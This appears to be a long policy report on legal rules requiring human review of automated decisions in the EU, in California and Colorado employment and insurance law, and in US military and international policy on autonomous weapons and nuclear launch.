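National authorities can fine a developer or deployer that breaches its main duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. In the 2024 text, these fines apply to breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides how far it will fine public authorities, which are among the main bodies that must do the assessment. The Act does not give a rejected applicant any compensation.

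None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

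Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act covers a system that was on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the original text) only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer, however, could keep using an old recruitment tool outside the rules for years, as long as the developer does not significantly change its design. This gives developers a reason to leave a design alone, even where a redesign would make the system easier to oversee.

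### The missing standard and the missing number

Article 14 leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standard for oversight is EN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency.

EN 18229-1, the standard that covers human oversight, is not finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management, while the rest were still in development. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports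 that a complete draft of the related standard on risk management existed by December 2025. Until EN 18229-1 is published, each developer has to work out for itself what effective oversight of its system requires.

A more basic criticism of Article 14 is that it requires developers to enable overseers to notice errors but doesn't specify how many they should notice. Recruiters using one version of the recruitment tool might find nine in ten of the applications it wrongly marked down, while equally competent recruiters using another version find only one in ten. The developers of both versions could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and argue that they had enabled oversight. Article 15 requires developers to declare the software's accuracy in the instructions, but not how accurate the recruiter and the software are together.

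Article 14 sets no numerical standard for oversight, and the argument for this is that duties must be proportionate. The article matches oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and no single figure could suit job applications, emergency calls and border checks. In recruitment, it may not be clear what counts as an error, since two good recruiters can disagree about the same applicant. The article still requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could find that a tool fails that test if reviewers almost never catch its errors. The Act's rules on risk management also require developers to test their systems against thresholds the developers set in advance.

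This is a good argument against setting one pass mark for every system, but a weaker one against the more modest demand that developers measure how well oversight works and publish the result, which is close to what Green proposed for government algorithms. The developer of the recruitment tool could hide 50 strong applications among those its software marked down, ask recruiters to review the whole pile under normal time pressure, and report how many of the 50 they found. The size of such a test can be matched to the risk, so proportionality is no objection to it. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, but if EN 18229-1 did, developers that wanted the presumption of compliance would have to run it.

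## US state laws that require a person to review firings, insurance denials and other decisions

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR or to the AI Act, so the rules on who must check an automated decision come mostly from the states. From 1 July 2027, employers in California will need a person to confirm certain firings before they act on an automated score. From 1 January 2027, employers in Colorado will have to give fired workers an explanation and, in many cases, a human review after the decision. Since 2025, California has also barred health insurance software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity.

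### California's rule on firing and discipline

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, to assist or replace human discretion. The parcel company's driver scores fit this definition. Public and private employers of every size must comply.

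An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no such ban in any other US state. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A manager who discovers that the driver's scanner was broken would have to disregard the score, though the company could still fire the driver for another reason.

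The word "primarily" extends SB 947 to cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. In the EU, unless the SCHUFA ruling applies, a manager's five-minute review of the file can end the driver's protection under Article 22, whereas the California law requires such a review and lets the driver keep his other rights. But SB 947 does not define "primarily", so a company could claim that it gave the score and a supervisor's opinion equal weight and therefore owed the driver nothing.

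The corroboration can come from supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, suggests that a manager will need to go through all of these, but the text lists them only as examples. It also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the score. If the manager checks the driver's low score against the scanner's records, she will find six late parcels, as the software did, and will have corroborated the decision without learning that the scanner was broken. Customer complaints could likewise serve both as an input to the score and as support for it.

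When the company tells the driver he is fired, it must give him a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and state that the company may not retaliate against him for using his rights. If he asks, he gets a "meaningful, objective description" of his data that the system used. He has no right to the score or to a second review.

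Under the law, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. In the driver's case, the company would have to produce evidence that the manager opened his file, such as her notes. However, the clause starts with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently left over from an earlier version, and ends with a "disciplinary or termination decision". Because of this drafting flaw, an employer could argue that the burden never shifts in an ordinary firing, although a court might well treat a firing for poor performance as disciplinary.

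The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for one firing, but a company that dismissed 200 drivers a week without a proper check would owe $100,000 a week if each dismissal counted as one violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies. The driver cannot sue under the law himself. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, confirms that the bill contains no private right of action.

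The driver therefore depends on officials who may never hear of his case. The company itself decides whether it relied primarily on the score, and if it decides it did not, it sends no notice, so he may never learn that a score existed. The manager would know, and the law protects her too, because it bans retaliation against any employee who alleges a violation or helps an investigation.

### What changed after the 2025 veto

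Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, reproduces his reasons. He shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even innocuous tools. He also thought its restrictions were too broad. The bill would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to a system, and he considered ratings a useful way to reward good workers. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, he expected forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency to deal with other parts of the problem.

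McNerney removed the duty to tell workers and job applicants about a system before using it. He also removed the rule that employers could not rely mainly on customer reviews, and employers can cite those reviews as corroboration.

The bill shrank again between June and September. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, which would have made it much harder to comply by just checking a score against its own inputs. It gave workers a copy of up to twelve months of their data, where the final law gives them a description. It banned employers from basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behaviour, whereas the final law bans predicting or punishing the exercise of legal rights. The June version also protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", the term app companies use for closing a driver's account, while the final text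 protects employees. Uber and Lyft, which opposed the bill in June, can probably still deactivate drivers who count as contractors without following the law.

These cuts probably allowed the bill to be signed, but they most weakened the provisions that would have helped a worker find a mistake. The bill still requires somebody to check the decision.

### Colorado's right to a review afterwards

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and never enforced it. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

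Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent discrimination. It imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops these duties, along with notices to the attorney general, and instead requires that people be told about automated decisions and gives them rights after an adverse one. The old law also provided for human review on appeal where technically feasible.

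Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the duties apply when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Clerical uses do not count. This threshold is lower than California's, which uses the word "primarily". A score that made up a fifth of the reasons for firing the driver would probably meet Colorado's threshold if he would have kept his job without it.

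The company must give notice before using the system, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to explain how the person affected can find out which system it used and where their data came from. If the person asks, the company must also explain how to correct inaccurate data and provide an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

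The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, not default to the software's output, and have enough information to understand its limitations and main factors. The developer must supply instructions for this review and disclose the system's known limitations. This is a good definition, better than anything in SB 947, but it doesn't require that reviewers have enough time. A trained manager with full authority but too many reviews to do carefully could satisfy most of it on paper.

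The right to correct data would only partly help the driver with his scanner. He can ask the company to correct the record of six late parcels, but the law does not require it to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". He needs the human review to get the score reconsidered. If the company employs thousands of drivers and argues that reviewing each dismissal would cost too much, the statute does not resolve that dispute. It also does not require the company to keep paying him in the meantime.

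Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must normally give a company sixty days to correct a violation before he acts, if he thinks it can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. The maximum penalty under the state's consumer protection law is $20,000 per violation, far higher than California's $500. But the legislature gave his department only $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the state is unlikely to take up many fired workers' cases.

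The law's effect also depends on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) filed a first draft on 11 August. It would require employers to give the principal reasons for a decision, and according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the draft specifies who is qualified to conduct the human review and which records employers must keep.

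### The same firing under three sets of rules

California's privacy agency has also written regulations on automated decisions, which can apply to firings. They were issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations bind only businesses covered by the act, mainly larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A small courier firm or a city government could therefore be subject to SB 947 but not to the privacy regulations.

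The privacy rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, a company must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how the system reached its result. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

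If the parcel company is large enough for the privacy rules to apply and the driver is an employee, the company's duties to him depend on how it fired him and in which state.

| How the firing happened | California, SB 947 | California privacy rules | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sends the letter and nobody looks at it | Illegal | Legal, with prior notice and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person | Legal, with notice, an explanation and a human review where commercially reasonable |
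| The manager clicks "approve" without opening the file | Illegal, because nobody corroborated the score | The same duties, because her click is not human involvement | The same duties |
| The manager checks the file and agrees, but the score is the main reason | Legal, with a written notice and a description of his data on request | No duties | The same duties |
| The score is one real but lesser reason among several | No corroboration or notice required | No duties | The same duties, if the score affected the outcome |

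Under the privacy rules, a manager's careful review ends the company's duties, on the assumption that the driver no longer needs them. Under SB 947, her review makes the firing lawful, but the driver still learns that a score led to it. Colorado's duties hardly depend on her review. This helps the driver in the third case, because a careful manager who knows nothing about the scanner can still be wrong, and he can tell someone about the mistake.

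In the first two cases he is better off in California, where a person must corroborate the score before the company can use it to fire him. In Colorado, the dismissal takes effect before he is offered a review, and he may have lost his flat by then.

For decisions short of firing, Colorado's law covers more than SB 947 does. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company whose AI cameras penalised van drivers when other cars cut them off, so the drivers missed a bonus. SB 947 would probably not help them, because losing a bonus is not clearly discipline. Colorado's law covers reductions in pay, as well as job applicants, whom SB 947 leaves out.

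### Arguments about cost and breadth

Business groups opposed SB 947 until the end. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and potential penalties. According to the committee's analysis, a coalition that included the Chamber argued that the bill regulated low-risk uses in businesses of every size, would lead to expensive lawsuits over any misstep, and would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The coalition said it understood concerns about firings based solely on software but argued that the bill was not tailored to them.

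McNerney replied that the bill bans no software and only requires a person to be involved in the most serious decisions. His supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, which sells CV help, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. A commercial survey is weak evidence of how often employers let software fire people, but it makes the opponents' position awkward. If hardly any employers do this, banning the practice would burden almost no one, and if many do, the concern that opponents claimed to share is serious.

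The complaint about breadth was fairer in June than it is now. The final law still defines automated systems very broadly, but its main duties apply only when an employer disciplines or fires someone. Reading a personnel file before a dismissal might take half an hour, and many employers already do it to protect themselves against lawsuits. Companies that discipline thousands of workers by algorithm, which the law is meant to cover, will pay more. An employer and a union can agree to waive the law if their contract does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management. Some aircraft and defence work is exempt.

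In Colorado, the argument is about the attorney general's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks that companies get at least twelve months after the rules are final before their first duties begin. He also complains that the department has published no cost estimate. The request for more time seems reasonable, because the rules are due to become final only weeks or days before companies must follow them. The department has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise would not bind it later.

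Crenshaw mainly objects to a presumption in the October draft. The rules would presume that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply to a manager who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate system, so employers would have less reason to pay for real review.

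He is right that agreement alone proves little, but the draft already lets the company rebut the presumption by showing that she independently reviewed substantial information. That gives the company a reason to have her do the review and to keep a record of it. Without the presumption, the driver, or an attorney general's office with less than one full-time employee for this work, would have to prove what she was thinking.

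Crenshaw also objects that the draft's standard for human review is stricter than the statute, which he says requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires, among other things, that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups instead asked the department for stronger rules.

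Union leaders were mostly pleased with California's results. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls it "a breakthrough moment" after a time with no rules at all. "No rules at all" is a slight exaggeration, since California's civil rights regulator had applied its anti-discrimination rules to automated hiring and firing since October 2025. But those rules deal with bias, which was not the problem with the driver's broken scanner.

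### Health insurance denials and what a signature proves

Colorado's law covers insurance and health care but exempts most organisations in those fields. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing law on algorithms, and most of its duties do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. The law therefore does little for a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

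Health insurers often refuse to cover treatments that they do not consider medically necessary. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, prohibits AI tools, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on that ground. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use software to help, but it must take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on data about groups.

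Before 2025, California already required a qualified clinician to make such denials, and insurers elsewhere often promise the same in their policies. Two disputes from 2023 show that this requirement can guarantee little.

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on a process called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. For each claim, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. Claims that failed this check went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues clicked and submitted without opening patients' files.

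Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple matching tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it checked claims only after treatment, so nobody was refused care because of it. But patients could still be billed for tests they had already had. And if PxDx only matched codes, it is hard to see why Cigna needed a doctor's name on the result, except that its rules or the law required one.

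Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue, including the argument that Cigna's plans promised a medical director's judgment and patients did not get it. Cigna denies wrongdoing.

A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to stop paying for elderly patients' care against their doctors' advice. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health programme for older people. nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing them with earlier patients. One of the patients in the lawsuit, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid for his care after the company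 stopped covering his therapy.

The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. That figure doesn't show how often the tool is wrong overall, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the lawsuit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, the company would rarely learn of its other mistakes. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

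STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. If that is accurate, UnitedHealth's reply can be true, because a person made each decision, but someone who must stay within 1% of a prediction has almost no room to disagree with it.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead because the plan documents told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the allegations are true.

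A doctor's signature on a denial proves only that the doctor was willing to sign it. In the Cigna case, the signers allegedly did not look at the patient, and in the UnitedHealth case they allegedly were not free to disagree. Rewording the duty to sign would fix neither problem. An inspector would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case, which records they opened, how often they overruled the software, and what happened to those who overruled it often. Insurers' computers already record much of this. SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect the software, but it does not require insurers to publish any of these figures. It also sets no minimum review time, though its requirement to consider the patient's history would be very hard to meet in 1.2 seconds.

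California's law also would not have helped Lokken, even if he had lived there, because federal law largely stops states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law also exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress could do the same to the newer state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name.

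An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Through an order, the administration can only sue states, put pressure on them and ask Congress to act. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. In the December order, the administration had promised to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. That list does not include rules about private employers firing people, although California could argue that SB 947 is an ordinary employment law, even though it mentions software.

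Supporters of a federal override argue that a company operating in fifty states cannot follow fifty definitions of an automated decision. The firing in the table is a good example, because the same click by a manager has different consequences under two sets of rules in the same state. But the proposals so far would mostly remove the state rules without giving the driver a federal right to have a person review his dismissal.

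Colorado also faces a lawsuit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which asked a federal court in spring 2026 to block the 2024 law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court ordered him not to enforce that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order therefore also covers SB 26-189, even though the new law dropped the duties on discrimination that drew most of the criticism. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still expected both SB 26-189 and California's privacy rules to take effect on 1 January.

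## Human control over weapons and nuclear launch

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and US state laws do not govern how the armed forces use weapons. The main US rule on human control over weapons is an internal policy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The department can rewrite this policy, waive part of it and judge its own compliance. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

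### What the Pentagon requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires the armed services to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If a commander sends drones to destroy a particular formation of tanks, the drones are semi-autonomous even if they steer themselves and time their own attack, because the commander picked the formation. If she instead sends them to destroy any tank of a certain model that they find in a ten-kilometre square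 during the next hour, they are autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop them.

In the second case, nobody approves the strike on each particular tank, and the directive does not require anyone to. The commander exercises judgment over the use of force beforehand, by choosing the model of tank, the square and the hour. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the word is flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and they could lose the ship if they had to approve each shot. But this flexibility also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a commander used too little judgment.

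The design rules are meant to ensure that the drones follow the commander's decisions after launch. The drones must complete their attacks within the time and area she intended. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

Testing must be realistic and include enemies who adapt, for example by using decoys. The services must look for unanticipated behaviour and retest the software when it changes after deployment. They must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure and leaves officials to develop minimum thresholds. Article 14 of the AI Act also sets no numerical threshold for its requirements.

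The directive also requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons twice, though not to approve each strike. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before deployment, a similar panel checks that tests and training have confirmed this.

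Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by shooting at equipment such as incoming missiles. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 congressional report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Pentagon as saying little about how it applies the directive. The Pentagon may have built no weapon that needed the review, officials may have categorized weapons to avoid it, or reviews may have happened in secret.

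### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required an annual review of it. The update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

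A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update of the directive's terms.

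The deadline passed in early September. No revised directive seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires, although its practice may have changed. The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

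### "Meaningful human control"

Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, instead use the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners brought it into the UN talks in the 2010s, and philosophers have since built a theory of responsibility on it. No treaty defines the phrase, but it sounds stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because control suggests that a person can still affect the outcome, whereas judgment may end when the commander releases the weapon.

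In practice, the two standards overlap more than their wording suggests. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) does not call for approval of each strike either. It proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The drones hunting for tanks could be legal under such a treaty if their search area was small enough and their search time short enough.

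The Pentagon and the ICRC disagree mainly about whether autonomous weapons may target people. An American commander could use an autonomous weapon to find and kill enemy soldiers if the weapon had passed the senior review and its use complied with the law of war. The ICRC would ban that weapon. The ICRC's limits on area and time would also bind every state that joined the treaty, whereas the Pentagon's limits depend on what the commander intended.

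### The case for a treaty

Part of the case for a treaty rests on dignity. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection applies less to artillery, even though gunners have long killed people they never saw, because a gunner, or someone directing the fire, at least decides that there is a target in that place at that time. A commander who watches an area for an hour and then immediately releases an autonomous weapon comes close to making that decision, but not if the weapon goes on to search for two days.

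The law of war also gives a good reason to treat people differently from equipment, as the ICRC does. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A tank is nearly always a military object, so software can usually identify it as a military target by recognising the model. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer guarding his sheep, and detecting the rifle is not enough to determine which.

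Supporters of a treaty also want someone to be held accountable for mistakes. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose drones hit a bus that resembled a military truck may have had neither. Directive 3000.09 requires the commander to use the weapon with "appropriate care", which is hard to enforce. A treaty that capped the area and duration of an attack would give courts a specific rule for judging the commander's conduct.

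### The case against

Opponents argue that human approval can be too slow. If fifty drones attack a ship at once, a sailor cannot approve fifty shots in time. This is a strong argument for autonomous defence, but it is weak as an objection to the ICRC's proposal, which would restrict such systems without banning them because their targets are machines. Jamming is a harder problem, because an enemy who cuts the radio link to a drone also cuts off the person who would approve its strike. An army that insists on approval may therefore lose the use of the drone when it needs it.

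Autonomous weapons might also be more accurate. Software does not panic or take revenge, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes. This shows that precise weapons do not guarantee restraint, partly because armies can use them to strike more often. It doesn't show that a person would have aimed better in any given attack. The comparison also depends on how well people check a machine's output, and automation bias makes those checks less reliable.

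Some senior US defence leaders think the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its rivals do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, since the difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may be a software setting. The ICRC's counterexample is the treaty that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. But few armies depended on blinding lasers, and the ICRC itself says autonomous weapons already exist and are spreading fast.

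### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus. At their November 2026 review conference in Geneva, a group including Austria, Brazil and Mexico sought a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

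*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a commentary that favours a treaty, describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, "protocol" had become "an instrument", which left its legal force open. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

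The members therefore gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. The members will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold's pessimism seems justified, because any member can still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could draft a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

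### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons have a separate, stricter rule. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these is "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A system that launched unless someone vetoed it would violate this principle, because failing to veto a launch is not a positive action.

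The provision is a statement of policy without penalties, and it does not rule out AI in the steps before a launch, such as deciding whether a radar signal is a missile. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning makes the decision but can hardly check the warning. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

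Governments can accept a requirement for human control more easily for nuclear launch than for drones because they give up less. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little from launching a minute sooner, and a mistaken launch would do immense harm. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment in its account of their meeting. The two leaders did not define human control or arrange for either country to check the other's systems.

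Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account had a more general line, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

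If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it covers far more than the 2024 commitment, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But without a text, it is unclear what "involved" means. The commander who set the area and time for her drones was involved in one sense, and if that counts, neither country would have to change anything.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms AI vendors must accept. The Pentagon wanted permission to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on the department's classified networks, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and use in fully autonomous weapons.

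Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that they might prove critical for national defence, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

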